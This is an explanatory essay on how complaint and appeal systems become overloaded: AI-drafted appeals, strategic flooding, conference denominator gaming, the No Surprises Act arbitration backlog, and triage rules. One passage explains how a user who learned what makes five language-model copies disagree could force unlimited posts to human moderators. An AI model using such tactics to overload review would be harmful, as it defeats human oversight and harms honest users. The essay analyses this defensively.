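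Staff are much more certain. Media Drum World, summarising a Guardian report, quotes a British MP's caseworker who says half the emails her office receives involve AI. Deborah Evans, head of an association of council lawyers, says a typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to about 20. In TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, she mentions one of about 200 pages. A school governor quoted in The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025) says AI-assisted complaints from parents have soared, and the longest always turn out to be baseless.

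These are impressions from people who deal with complaints every day and may remember the worst ones best. The one firm count in the same coverage is much less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak two years earlier.

If Evans is right about length, though, the effect on an appeals channel could be large. Eighteen extra pages, at 100 seconds each, add 30 minutes to a review. That would raise the benefits agency's review time from 60 to 90 minutes and overload the agency even if the number of appeals stayed the same.

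### Appeals that people could not write before

Some of the additional cases come from people who had good grounds all along. The law firm Trowers notes that complicated procedures have long deterred people with legitimate grievances. The charity JUSTICE found that one in six people with a legal problem turn to AI for advice. Its *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people who were invited to share their chatbot conversations, and argues that these conversations contain information about needs the justice system doesn't meet. *Generative complaints* suggests, based on the American research, that chatbots may be especially useful to people who struggle with English.

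In City AM's *Inaccurate AI submissions strain overloaded Employment Tribunal*, an employment lawyer who acts for a London firm says that inaccurate arguments from chatbots also sometimes undermine an employee's own case. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants in the German social courts had become more likely to win.

Each month, 500 people wrongly suspended by the benefits agency do not appeal. If chatbots enabled all of them to do so, the agency would receive 1,500 appeals a month, which would take 1,500 hours at an hour each. It would be just as overloaded if its existing 1,000 appeals took 90 minutes each, but here every additional appeal would be justified. The agency therefore can't tell from a growing backlog whether people are wasting its time or whether it used to save time because people it had wronged didn't appeal.

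Britain's information regulator, the ICO, does not let public bodies reject a freedom of information request because a chatbot wrote it. Under its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, a request that meets the ordinary legal requirements is valid even if it misquotes the law or cites cases that do not exist. Staff can correct the errors, ask what the person wants and help them narrow a request that would cost too much to answer. They may refuse requests that are excessively burdensome, repeat earlier ones or aim to disrupt their work, whether or not AI was involved. The ICO says in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that none of this changes the law.

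The guidance covers information requests, but its reasoning applies even better to appeals. Someone who has lost her income may have a strong case even if a poor chatbot put false citations in her letter, because those citations don't affect whether the agency used the wrong payroll figure. An agency that rejected AI-written appeals would also have to identify them, and it would sometimes reject, by mistake, appeals that people had written themselves.

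### What hurried reviewers miss

Research on patent examiners links less time to worse decisions. Naito cites evidence that examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions cut the time they had for each application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners had presumably gained experience by then, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. But a promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work.

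Hurry probably made the examiners more lenient because refusing a patent takes the effort of finding an earlier invention or some other defect. Hurried appeal reviewers might instead become stricter, because the software has already given a reason for the suspension and a reviewer who wants to reverse it has to find out what went wrong.

Bartolucci and Vivo show why even conscientious reviewers might check less when they are busy. In their model, a reviewer examines an AI draft only if the probability that it contains an error exceeds

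π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of making other cases wait, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the harm from an error that gets through. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold. In one example, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the work and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then ignore many drafts they would previously have checked, just when more of the drafts contain errors. The model describes how reviewers should behave if they want to minimise total costs, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test it on real reviewers.

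Suppose each appeal to the benefits agency needs 90 minutes, but the agency allows only 75, and its hurried reviewers miss 100 of the 500 justified appeals. The backlog disappears from the agency's figures. But every upheld suspension goes to the tribunal, which now receives 600 cases a month instead of 500. The 100 wrongly suspended people go without their payments while they wait for the tribunal. The overturn rate falls from 50% to 40%, which managers could easily mistake for a sign that chatbots were producing weaker appeals.

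They could find out by having someone re-review a random 60 of the 600 upheld suspensions, with the full 90 minutes for each. They would expect to find ten mistakes. The check would take 90 hours, enough time for the hurried reviewers to decide 72 more appeals.

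## How can repeated or conflicting submissions overload reviewers on purpose?

Strategic flooding means submitting many cases to delay, exhaust or exploit a review process. Each filing may look like an ordinary appeal, and some may be justified, so reviewers often can't recognise a flood from any one of them. Flooding is possible because a case can take far less work to file than to review.

### One minute to file, an hour to review

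Suppose the invented benefits agency records conflicting documents and sends every case that has them to a human reviewer. This helps people like Omar, whose former employer's letter contradicted the tax office's file. It also lets anyone take up an hour of a reviewer's time by submitting a contradictory document, true or false.

If a contradictory filing takes one minute to make and an hour to review, a person could use up the agency's 250 spare hours by making 250 filings, which would take about four hours. Software that produced a filing every ten seconds could make them in about 42 minutes.

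The agency can narrow the gap by reducing the time each review takes. If all 250 filings are about the same decision, staff can join them into one case and spend five minutes on each to see whether it adds anything. That takes about 21 hours, plus an hour to decide the case. The filer would then need about 3,000 filings, or 50 hours' work, to use up the spare time. Joining cases doesn't help when the filings concern 250 different people, because each of them needs a separate decision.

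The rule is weak because it treats disagreement as a sign that a case needs careful thought, even when one party can create the disagreement at will. Ignoring contradictory documents would be worse, since Omar's letter was true. A quick check before the full review, such as a call to the employer, would protect him with less work, though the agency would still need reviewers for the cases a call didn't settle.

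Automated checks can have the same weakness. The moderation method that Wawer and Chudziak tested sends some posts to a human when five copies of a language model disagree. A user who learned what makes the copies disagree could create as much work for the moderators as she liked. Leaving low-risk posts to the software would protect the moderators during a flood of posts, but honest users with low-risk disputes would lose human review.

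### Why someone would flood a queue

From the filer's point of view, a filing is worth making if

pG + D > c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, G is the gain if it does, D is the value of the delay it causes, and c is the cost of filing, including any fee or penalty. Most people appeal because they think they have a good chance of winning something they need. A flood can be worthwhile even if p is zero.

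Anyone who benefits from the present situation gains from delay. The benefits agency keeps paying claimants during an internal review, so a claimant whose suspension was correct receives one extra payment if the review takes 30 days and three if it takes 90. A firm that filed hopeless appeals for many such claimants, in return for a share of the payments, would earn more as the queue grew longer. Once a case reaches the tribunal, payments normally stop, so the agency is the one that gains from delay. It could delay a ruling by sending the tribunal thousands of pages of records, and some claimants would give up.

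A second aim is to tire reviewers so that they check less. This works only if tired reviewers make mistakes in the filer's favour, as the hurried patent examiners seem to have done. If hurried appeal reviewers uphold more suspensions instead, flooding them would hurt honest claimants without helping the filer.

Some filers hope that nobody will review their case in time. Whether that helps them depends on the default outcome, which is what happens when reviewers miss the deadline. Suppose an agency receives 1,500 appeals in a month and has time to review 1,250. If unreviewed appeals succeed automatically, the other 250 people win whether or not they were entitled to the money. If unreviewed appeals fail automatically, those people lose, and the agency saves money by having too few reviewers.

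A filer can also profit from volume even when most filings fail. If each filing costs €1 and has a 2% chance of winning €100, it brings in €2 on average. A thousand filings would then earn an average of €1,000 after costs, but reviewers would have to examine all of them, including the roughly 980 that lose.

### Changing the odds for other cases

The least obvious tactic is to submit cases that are meant to lose. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work at scientific conferences. Many AI conferences accept a similar share of papers every year. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted about 25.5% on average between 2021 and 2025, and the rate barely moved even though submissions grew from about 6,700 in 2019 to more than 30,000 in 2025. If organisers keep the rate fixed, they accept more papers as submissions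 rise.

Let α be the conference's usual acceptance rate, N_h the number of papers by human researchers and N_a the number of fake papers that an attacker generates with AI. If reviewers reject every fake, the acceptance rate for the human papers becomes

α × (1 + N_a/N_h)

A conference that accepts 25% of submissions would accept 2,500 of 10,000 human papers. If an attacker added 2,000 fakes, the conference would accept 3,000 papers, all by humans, raising the acceptance rate for human papers to 30%. The 500 extra places would go to papers just below the old cut-off, so the attacker would gain most by having several borderline papers of their own. Other people's borderline papers would benefit too.

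Shan and colleagues cite an estimate that an automated system can produce a paper for $15, so 2,000 fake papers would cost $30,000. If reviewers spent a total of ten hours on each fake, the conference would lose 20,000 hours of mostly unpaid work. The attacker could then resubmit rejected papers to the next conference at almost no cost.

Nobody has shown that such an attack has taken place, and the argument depends on organisers keeping the acceptance rate fixed during one. The rate's past stability is limited evidence that they would, because organisers who noticed thousands of worthless papers could leave them out of the count. Shan and colleagues reply that software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable, and that screening papers by hand would move the burden from reviewers to the conference chairs. Quick screening could also reject papers by honest researchers who use AI to polish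 their English. Shan and colleagues would prefer conferences to announce in advance a range for the number of papers they will accept, so that extra submissions no longer create extra places, but a conference might then have to reject good papers in a strong year.

An appeals channel would have the same weakness if managers expected a fixed overturn rate. Suppose the benefits agency normally reverses 500 of 1,000 appeals, and someone adds 200 hopeless ones. Reviewers who felt bound to keep the rate at 50% would reverse 600, including 100 suspensions that were correct. The conference remedy would not work here, because a fixed number of reversals would leave people without money they were owed whenever the software made more mistakes than usual. The agency avoids both problems if managers set no target and reviewers judge each appeal on its merits.

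### Two systems built for hostile participants

LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a network of libraries that preserve online journals, is designed to keep working when some participants try to waste everyone else's time. Each library's computer typically checks its copy of a journal every three months by asking a random sample of other libraries to vote on the contents. If a large majority, such as 80%, disagree with its copy, it repairs the copy from one of theirs. If a similar majority agree, it does nothing. Any result in between triggers an alarm for a human operator.

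With ten votes and an 80% threshold, three votes against a good copy are enough to call the operator. This resembles the benefits agency's rule of sending every conflict to a reviewer, but LOCKSS controls who can demand attention and how much effort they must put in. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005) explain why these controls were needed in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*. In an earlier version, about 50 hostile computers could stop a network of 1,000 from checking and repairing its copies. The attacker only had to delay this work long enough for ordinary storage errors to damage the journals.

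The redesigned system uses admission control, meaning that a computer filters requests before doing any demanding work on them. It limits the rate of requests, favours computers that have behaved well, and gives newcomers lower priority. A computer that requests a long calculation from another must first do a comparable amount of calculation itself, so an attacker can't impose an hour's work by doing only a minute's. In simulations, attacks that abused the voting process did less harm than blocking the network, and an attacker had to block most of the network for months to do serious damage. The defences required spare computing capacity.

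BoLD (Alvarez et al., 2024) settles disputes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. It was built for Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions separately and reports the results to the main Ethereum blockchain. A participant who thinks a result is wrong can put up a deposit and claim a different one. Under Arbitrum's older method, rival claimants faced each other in separate contests, so an attacker with enough money for many deposits could force honest participants through one contest after another. Nobody could rely on the true result until the contests ended.

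BoLD puts all rival claims into a single contest. Participants who support the same result can act on each other's behalf, even if they have never been in contact. The two sides repeatedly halve the stretch of computation they disagree about until only one step is left, and the main blockchain checks that step. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 halvings. False claimants lose their deposits. An attacker can add more false claims by putting up more deposits, but cannot delay the final result beyond a fixed time limit.

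Benefit appeals lack most of the conditions that make these defences fair. A library's computer both requests and supplies votes, so its record shows whether it does its share. Claimants never review each other's cases, and most are newcomers. Extra calculation is about the same burden for every library, but an extra hour of form-filling might be a nuisance to a claims firm with software and impossible for someone in hospital. A library can also wait months for a repair, but Ruth might lose her home in that time.

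Deposits would exclude people whose income the agency has just stopped, even if it promised to refund those who won. BoLD can resolve a dispute cheaply because any computer that repeats the calculation gets the same answer, but no calculation can establish when Omar left his job.

The agency could still use two ideas from BoLD. It could handle rival filings about one decision together and set a deadline that doesn't move when more filings arrive. Before a reviewer starts work, it could also ask the parties exactly where they disagree, which in Omar's case is only one date.

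### Millions of disputes under the No Surprises Act

The largest real example of an overloaded review process is the one that handles payment disputes between medical providers and insurers in American health care. It shows what can happen when some parties can profit from filing in very large numbers, although the disputes are not appeals against AI decisions and patients are not parties to them.

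The No Surprises Act of 2020 protects patients from large, unexpected bills when, for example, they receive emergency care from a provider outside their insurer's network. The provider and the insurer must negotiate the price themselves. If they haven't agreed after 30 business days, either can take the dispute to a private, government-certified arbitrator. Each side proposes a price, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. One factor in that choice is the "qualifying payment amount", which is roughly the median price the insurer had agreed with providers in its network in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

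Federal officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year, according to Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that publishes the figures, counted 2,559,375 in 2025, about 150 times as many:

| Year | Disputes filed |
|---|---|
| 2022, from April | 200,184 |
| 2023 | 679,317 |
| 2024 | 1,463,868 |
| 2025 | 2,559,375 |

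These totals come from CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026). Holland & Hart's *Revamp of The No Surprises Act Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Process* (2026) gives a running total of 6.3 million disputes by the end of May 2026, which implies about 287,000 a month that year, up from 213,000 a month in 2025.

A few organisations file most No Surprises Act disputes. In the second half of 2025, the top ten filers accounted for about 66% of disputes and the top three for 38%, according to CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*. Providers won about 85% of the decisions. The largest filer was HaloMD, which conducts arbitration on behalf of providers. Fierce Healthcare's *New CMS data spotlight continued rise in No Surprises Act disputes* (2026) reports that HaloMD filed 19% of disputes in each of the last two quarters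 of 2025, up from about 1% of claims in 2023.

Healthcare Dive (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that puts total payouts from these awards at almost $15 billion in 2025, more than six times what providers would have received at in-network prices. A CMS spokesperson told the newspaper that "the system is being gamed to get higher prices".

### Ineligible disputes and default wins

Hoadley and colleagues describe lawsuits in which insurers accuse the biggest filers, including providers and intermediaries, of knowingly filing ineligible disputes to overwhelm the system and win by default. Anthem, an insurer, alleges that SCP Health, a large provider group, and others filed 954 disputes in one day, of which 943 were ineligible. Anthem says it still lost 329 of them. Federal judges have dismissed several of the lawsuits against HaloMD after concluding that courts had no authority to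 intervene, according to Healthcare Dive. Those dismissals don't establish whether HaloMD knew that any of its disputes were ineligible.

America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade body, estimates from a survey that 39% of disputes are ineligible. According to CMS, the responding side, usually an insurer, challenged the eligibility of 42% of disputes in the second half of 2025, but arbitrators found only 19% ineligible. Insurers save money when an arbitrator rejects a dispute, while arbitrators often aren't paid for eligibility checks and earn a fee if the case goes ahead. The true share could therefore be above 19%, but a survey of insurers can't establish how far above.

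The share of disputes that arbitrators reject has fallen from about 69% in the first half of 2022 to 19%. CMS credits better forms, automatic checks and filers' growing familiarity with the rules. But the total has grown so much that 19% still amounts to about 260,000 disputes in six months, more than the total number of disputes in all of 2022, and someone has to check each one before rejecting it.

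Default wins are also common. If only one side pays its fees and names a price, the arbitrator must rule for that side. This happened in 17% of decisions in the second half of 2025, and providers won 90% of those, or about 175,000. Some insurers may have been unable to keep up with the volume, which would be the aim of a deliberate flood, while others chose not to take part. Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025) points out that a federal appeals court ruled in June 2025 that providers cannot sue to collect an award, which gives insurers in that court's region less reason to contest one. Defaults explain little of the providers' overall success, since providers also won 84% of the decisions in which both sides took part.

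Despite the volume, arbitrators closed about 6% more disputes than they received in the second half of 2025, and made 62% of their decisions within 30 business days, up from 37% in the first half. They kept up partly because the parties pay for each review. Those fees came to $844 million in the first half of 2025, according to Hoadley and colleagues, so arbitrators could afford to expand as disputes increased. The benefits agency has no such income, so more appeals would leave it with less reviewer time for each.

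The number of arbitrators also depends on the government. It certified two more in 2025, bringing the total to 15, but in November 2026 it refused to recertify two existing ones (Casolo, 2026, *Feds deny recertification to 2 No Surprises arbitrators*). CMS's figures show that arbitrators became faster, but not whether their decisions became more or less accurate.

### Do frequent wins show abuse or underpayment?

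Providers say they win so often because insurers pay too little. According to Fierce Healthcare, they argue that insurers undercut them in negotiations and leave them no choice but arbitration. If an insurer underpays for the same service 10,000 times, a provider may have 10,000 good cases. A few filers may also submit a large share of the disputes for innocent reasons, since the three largest filers represent thousands of clinicians and an intermediary can handle paperwork that a small practice couldn't manage alone.

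A federal appeals court has partly supported the providers' complaint about the benchmark, known as the qualifying payment amount. Insurers calculate it themselves under government rules, and in August 2026 the court struck down two of those rules, as Mondaq's *No Surprises Act* explains. One had let insurers include "ghost rates", which are prices in contracts with providers who never perform the service. The other had excluded bonus payments. Both rules could make the benchmark lower than what insurers actually pay, but the ruling doesn't establish how much too low the benchmark was.

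The way arbitrators choose also matters. Suppose an arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the price she considers fair. If the insurer offers Q, the provider asks for P, and the fair price F lies between them, the provider wins when

P < 2F − Q

If the insurer offers $100 and the arbitrator thinks $200 is fair, the provider can win with any price below $300. Frequent wins suggest that insurers' offers are too low, as providers say, but they don't show that the winning prices are fair.

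Some awards are too high for a moderately low benchmark to easily explain. HaloMD's median award in the first quarter of 2025 was 9.2 times the qualifying payment amount. If that benchmark were $100 and the insurer offered the same amount, the arbitrator would have to consider more than $510 fair before choosing $920. This may be partly because some benchmarks are tiny, so a small difference in dollars becomes a large multiple. In 2024, among nerve and muscle procedures with awards of more than 30 times the benchmark, the median benchmark was only $76, according to the Congressional Research Service.

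Win rates also vary with the rules. Virginia runs its own arbitration system for some disputes, and providers won 45% of its cases in the year to May 2025, compared with 85% in the federal system in 2024. The Virginia system handled 252 cases, while more than 34,000 disputes from Virginia went to the federal one. Hoadley and colleagues report provider win rates of about 60% in Washington, 66% in New Jersey and 81% in New York. These state systems don't cover the same disputes as the federal one, so the gaps may partly reflect different cases. Even so, the gaps make it hard to treat the federal 85% win rate as a direct measure of underpayment.

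The evidence suggests that large filers are seeking profit from volume more than trying to overload the system. A provider that expects to win 85% of its cases wants quick decisions because it is waiting for the money. But an ineligible dispute can succeed only if the arbitrator or the insurer fails to catch it, so a provider filing one would benefit from overload, though nobody has proved in court that the large filers intended to cause it. Underpayment could explain many of the providers' wins, but not why so many disputes break the eligibility rules.

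### Fees, batches and cooling-off periods

Both sides in a dispute pay an administrative fee, and the loser generally pays the arbitrator as well. In June 2026, officials cut the administrative fee from $115 to $15, after earlier proposing to raise it to $150. CMS wanted to make arbitration more accessible, but Tiber Creek Group's *The Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rule* (2026) warns that the lower fee could attract more disputes and worsen the backlog. The growth in disputes up to May 2026 happened before the cut, so the lower fee did not cause it.

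The change makes smaller claims worth filing. Suppose the arbitrator charges $500, which was within the permitted range for a single dispute in 2024, and the provider has an 85% chance of winning:

| | $115 fee | $15 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's expected fees | $190 | $90 |
| Smallest gain worth pursuing | $224 | $106 |
| Insurer's expected fees | $540 | $440 |
| Insurer's fees per dollar of the provider's | $2.84 | $4.89 |

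The calculation leaves out staff time. Both sides save $100 per dispute, but the saving matters more to the provider, whose fees fall by half. Cheap arbitration can also improve negotiations, because an insurer that expects to lose $440 in fees has a reason to make a better offer. The fee does little to discourage ineligible disputes, because the filer loses only $15 if an arbitrator rejects one without charging for the eligibility check.

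Providers can also combine claims in a batch. McDermott+'s *It's been served* explains that officials first proposed a limit of 25 items because arbitrators might be unable to decide very large batches on time, but settled on 50 after stakeholders objected. The limit applies to disputes whose negotiations began on or after 1 November 2026. The items must involve the same provider and payer and a similar condition, and normally fall within 30 business days, according to Legal 500's *Important Federal IDR Operational Updates Continue To Be Implemented This Month* (2026).

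Batching reduces both the review time and the filing fee for each item. If a batch of 50 items took an arbitrator ten times as long as a single item, the review time per item would fall by 80% and the administrative fee per item would fall by 98%, from $15 to 30 cents. Arbitrators' total workload would still rise if providers responded by submitting more than five times as many items.

CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) is also meant to reduce the work of checking eligibility. Insurers will have to state on payment notices whether the federal process applies and enter their plans in a public register. Arbitrators will have five business days to decide whether a dispute is eligible. The government is introducing these changes in stages, and in November 2026 the register and the five-day limit had not yet started because the online platform did not support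 them. Insurers told Fierce Healthcare that the rule would do little to stop flooding.

The law already limited repeated filing. After an arbitrator's decision, the party that filed must wait 90 days before bringing another dispute against the same opponent over the same or a similar service. Congress hoped the two sides would use the decision as a guide to settle similar claims during this cooling-off period. CMS reported in June 2026 that it was unclear whether the period had prevented any disputes. Providers filed about 11% of disputes after a cooling-off period ended, which suggests that they had often waited without reaching a settlement.

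The limit has also created work. The responding side objects to 11% of disputes because a cooling-off period is still running, and arbitrators reject about 4% of disputes for that reason. At the 2025 volume, that would be about 280,000 objections a year, with roughly 100,000 upheld. Insurers complain that some providers take their disputes to different arbitrators, which makes it harder to notice that a period is still running.

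Providers, by contrast, complain that each decision starts a new waiting period, so an emergency department that uses the same billing codes every day may never reach the end of one. If a decision arrives on day 89, the provider has to wait another 90 days. The new rules shorten the period to 30 business days for batches, but a provider must still wait until the last overlapping period ends. Legal 500 expects the new platform's automatic checks to keep many providers from filing on time, including those with valid claims.

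## Which appeals should be heard first, and by whom?

An agency that receives more appeals than its reviewers can handle has to decide which to review first. Triage means sorting appeals by eligibility, urgency and likely error to set the order and depth of review. Staff check that each appeal is eligible, group it with related ones, rank it and match it to a reviewer. Later they recheck a sample of the appeals they ranked low or turned away.

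Suppose the invented benefits agency now receives 1,500 appeals a month, half of them justified. Each takes an hour on average, and reviewers have 1,250 hours a month, so they fall 250 hours further behind each month. Suppose also the agency has stopped paying claimants during internal review, so people it wrongly suspended go without benefits while they wait.

### Checking eligibility

An official checks whether the person can appeal this decision, whether she filed in time and whether someone has already ruled on it. At five minutes each, checking 1,500 appeals takes 125 hours. If 150 are ineligible and would each have taken an hour to review, the check avoids 150 hours of review and saves the agency 25 hours overall. If fewer than one in 12 were ineligible, the check would take more time than it saved.

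Mistakes at this step can deny a review to people with good cases. If staff wrongly rejected 2% of the 1,350 eligible appeals, 27 people would lose their review, including about 15 whose payments should have been restored.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against 46 states, relies heavily on screening. According to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), it closed 8,300 files in 2025 before they reached a judge, 93% of them because the application did not contain what the rules require. Of the 31,800 applications that went further, it identified 22,750 as likely to be inadmissible and suitable for a single judge. A missing document is weak evidence about whether a state violated someone's rights, so a benefits agency should ask for the document before it closes the file.

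*AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a way to rank households for humanitarian aid, lets software build a queue for human review but not reject anyone. Under the same rule, the agency's software could flag an appeal as late, but an official would have to read the claimant's reasons for the delay before rejecting the appeal.

### Joining related appeals

Consolidation means joining all submissions about the same decision or issue into one case. If the agency gives every suspension a number, staff can file all submissions about it together, even if the claimant, her daughter and a charity have each written in. Staff can find different suspensions with a common cause by searching for those that share a data source, rule and stated reason.

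Software can also group cases by similarity. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Social Security Administration (SSA) sorted pending disability appeals into small batches with similar features. The usual staff handled the appeals, but in a different order that let them research a question once and use the answer for several cases. The temporary project appeared to reduce processing time and the need to redo faulty cases.

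A tribunal can settle a group of related appeals with one ruling. Rule 18 of the British benefits tribunal's procedure, set out in *General powers and provisions* (2014), lets the tribunal choose one or more lead cases and put the related ones on hold. When it decides the common issue, it sends the decision to every party in the group, and all of them are bound by it. Each party then has a month to ask the tribunal to exempt a case from the ruling.

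The benefits agency could treat Ruth's appeal this way. If 40 people a month lose payments because of late pay, a legal specialist could spend eight hours deciding how the rule works and ten minutes checking the dates in each of the other 39 cases. That would take 14.5 hours instead of 40 hours. Together with the eligibility check, this approach would reduce the monthly shortfall from 250 hours to about 200.

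But a mistake in a lead case harms the whole group. The tribunal misread the rule in Ruth's case, and if hers had been the lead case, 39 other people would have lost with her and depended on her to go to court. RPC's *Are you a leader or a follower?* describes a similar situation in a British tax dispute. The lead appellant, Nuffield Health, lost in 2013 and decided not to appeal, so another healthcare company, whose case had been on hold for almost two years, asked the tribunal to release it from the ruling.

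Getting out of a group of cases can be hard. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Muller Dairy (UK) Limited* (2023), the tribunal refused to release a company whose senior barrister argued that the company's facts differed from those of the lead case. A claimant without a lawyer may not realise that her facts are different. The law firm Clifford Chance's *First-tier Tribunal Rule 18* (2012) criticises the tax tribunal's version of the rule for letting a judge group cases first and tell the parties afterwards. A 2002 version required the tribunal to hear everyone affected before it decided the lead case.

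The choice of lead case matters too. *ARTG8558*, guidance from Britain's tax authority, HMRC, tells HMRC's litigators to apply for a direction and identify the lead case as soon as two suitable appeals exist. Appellants can apply as well, but an authority that applies first could propose the case it is most likely to win. The benefits agency could reduce these risks by asking claimants, before it groups them, whether their case differs from the others. It could also pick a lead claimant who has a lawyer, and use two lead cases if the facts fall into two patterns. People with urgent needs should get interim payments, because joining a group can make them wait longer.

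### The ranking rule

The agency can rank the remaining appeals by the harm that each minute of review is likely to prevent:

priority = chance of error × harm per day of delay / review minutes

Suppose the agency treats a day without a payment that covers rent as ten times as harmful as a day without a small supplement:

| | Rent payment | Small supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the suspension is wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
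| Harm per day of delay | 10 | 1 |
| Review minutes | 60 | 15 |
| Priority | 0.083 | 0.033 |

The rent appeal goes first, although a reviewer could finish four supplement appeals in the same time, because delaying it is expected to do more harm. If the rent appeal goes first, the supplement claimant waits an extra 60 minutes, and the delay multiplied by the expected harm is 60 × 0.5 × 1 = 30. If the supplement appeal goes first, the rent claimant waits an extra 15 minutes, and the product is 15 × 0.5 × 10 = 75.

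The order reverses if any one of these numbers changes enough. The supplement appeal should go first if it takes less than six minutes, if the rent appeal takes more than 150 minutes, or if the chance of error in the rent case falls below 0.2.

Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of keeping a case waiting and μ is the speed of service. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) explains that earlier researchers proved the rule minimises the total cost of waiting when each case's cost rises steadily with time.

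The harm from delay often doesn't rise steadily. If a landlord can evict a claimant on the 20th of the month, a few days' delay may do little harm before that date and great harm after it. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) shows that a common extension of the rule gives such cases priority only once they have missed their deadlines. In simulations of queues under normal load, prioritizing them earlier substantially reduced the total harm from delay. The agency should therefore record the eviction date and schedule the review to finish before it.

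The agency may also put a case in the wrong class. Suppose a tenth of the payments its software labels as supplements are really rent. The average harm per day in that class is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, almost double the figure in the table. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) proves that weighting the harm from delay by the classifier's errors in this way is the best policy when the queue is close to its capacity.

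Ranking appeals by expected harm divided by review time can push the most likely errors down the list. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals from an online marketplace, of which 19 succeeded. The successful appeals needed an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the rest. If harm is equal, an appeal with a 0.8 chance of error that takes 144 minutes to review ranks below one with a 0.4 chance that takes 60 minutes. This order still prevents more total harm, but the person with the stronger case waits longer because it is harder to investigate.

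### When low-ranked appeals never get heard

If the agency follows the ranking strictly, the 200 hours of work it can't do each month will always come from the bottom of the list. At an hour each, about 200 people a month would never get a review, because new appeals with higher scores would keep going ahead of them. More generally, mathematicians find that when a queue runs close to capacity under the cμ rule, almost the entire backlog is in the lowest-priority class.

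The European Court of Human Rights has ranked its cases since 2009. *The Court's Priority Policy* divides them into seven categories. Urgent cases come first, such as those involving a risk to life or a person detained because of the alleged violation. Category IV contains potentially well-founded complaints that don't involve core rights such as freedom from torture. By March 2021, 17,800 of these were waiting, and they took five to six years on average, according to the Court's *A Court that matters* (2021).

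The Court responded by moving about 650 of them into a new "impact" lane. A case qualifies if, for example, it could change a country's law or raises a significant new human rights issue. The Court can then also consider media coverage and political sensitivity. The average time for impact cases has fallen from 64 months to 28, and the target is 18, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026).

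That left 17,150 cases outside the lane. By January 2026 only about 6,650 category IV cases were pending, so the number outside the lane had also fallen. But the Court decided only 420 category IV cases in 2024 and 860 in 2025, so most of the fall must have happened in earlier years or come from cases that left the category in some other way. *‘A Court that matters’ to whom and for what?* (Çalı and Demir-Gürsel, 2021) questions the strategy, using academic freedom as an example.

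The benefits agency can prevent indefinite waits by adding points for time in the queue. If it adds 0.001 a day to each score, the supplement appeal's score will match that of a newly filed rent appeal after 50 days. It could instead reserve a tenth of its reviewer hours for the oldest cases. Neither measure adds reviewer hours, so as long as the agency is 200 hours short, they only spread the delay more evenly, and urgent cases will eventually wait longer too.

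### Choosing a reviewer

A reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision, no stake in it, and the skills to settle what is in dispute. The pattern of disagreement among sources or models can help show which skills a case needs, as in the routing methods described earlier. Specialists are scarce, so they should take the cases where they save the most time. If a legal specialist can settle Ruth's appeal in 20 minutes and a general reviewer would need 60, the specialist saves 40 minutes by taking it. Either of them could call Omar's former employer in ten minutes, so his case should go to the general reviewer.

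Specialisation can create a second queue. If the agency has one legal specialist and she is ill for a month, Ruth waits even if general reviewers are free. A manager who chooses reviewers case by case could also send expensive appeals to the strictest reviewers. The agency can limit both problems by training several people for each type of case and assigning appeals to them at random.

### How well do priority lanes work?

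SSA gives priority to disability appeals from people who are, for example, terminally ill, suicidal or unable to afford food or medicine. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, analysed hearings from 2010 to 2020:

| When staff flagged the case as critical | Median wait for a hearing decision |
|---|---|
| Before it reached the hearing office | 201 days |
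| While it was at the hearing office | 351 days |
| Never | 469 days |

GAO did not adjust for how complex the cases were, so the flag may not explain the whole difference. But it also found that staff usually moved a waiting case to a caseworker within a week of flagging it. The lane seems to have worked well for people staff identified early.

Staff also missed many eligible cases. Officials said most of the cases that another part of the Social Security Administration (SSA) had marked as homeless should have qualified for faster treatment, but only 28.5% had a flag that triggered it. The homeless label and the flag were in different data systems and had different effects. In 2024, SSA created a separate homeless category for hearings, and SSA (2024) now tells hearing offices to carry over the earlier label unless the person's circumstances have changed.

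In health insurance, a doctor can decide which appeals are urgent. A Medicare Advantage insurer normally has 30 days to decide an appeal about care the patient has not yet received, but only 72 hours if the patient's doctor says that waiting could seriously endanger her life, health or recovery. The insurer can't overrule the doctor on urgency, so the patient doesn't have to convince the insurer that her appeal is urgent.

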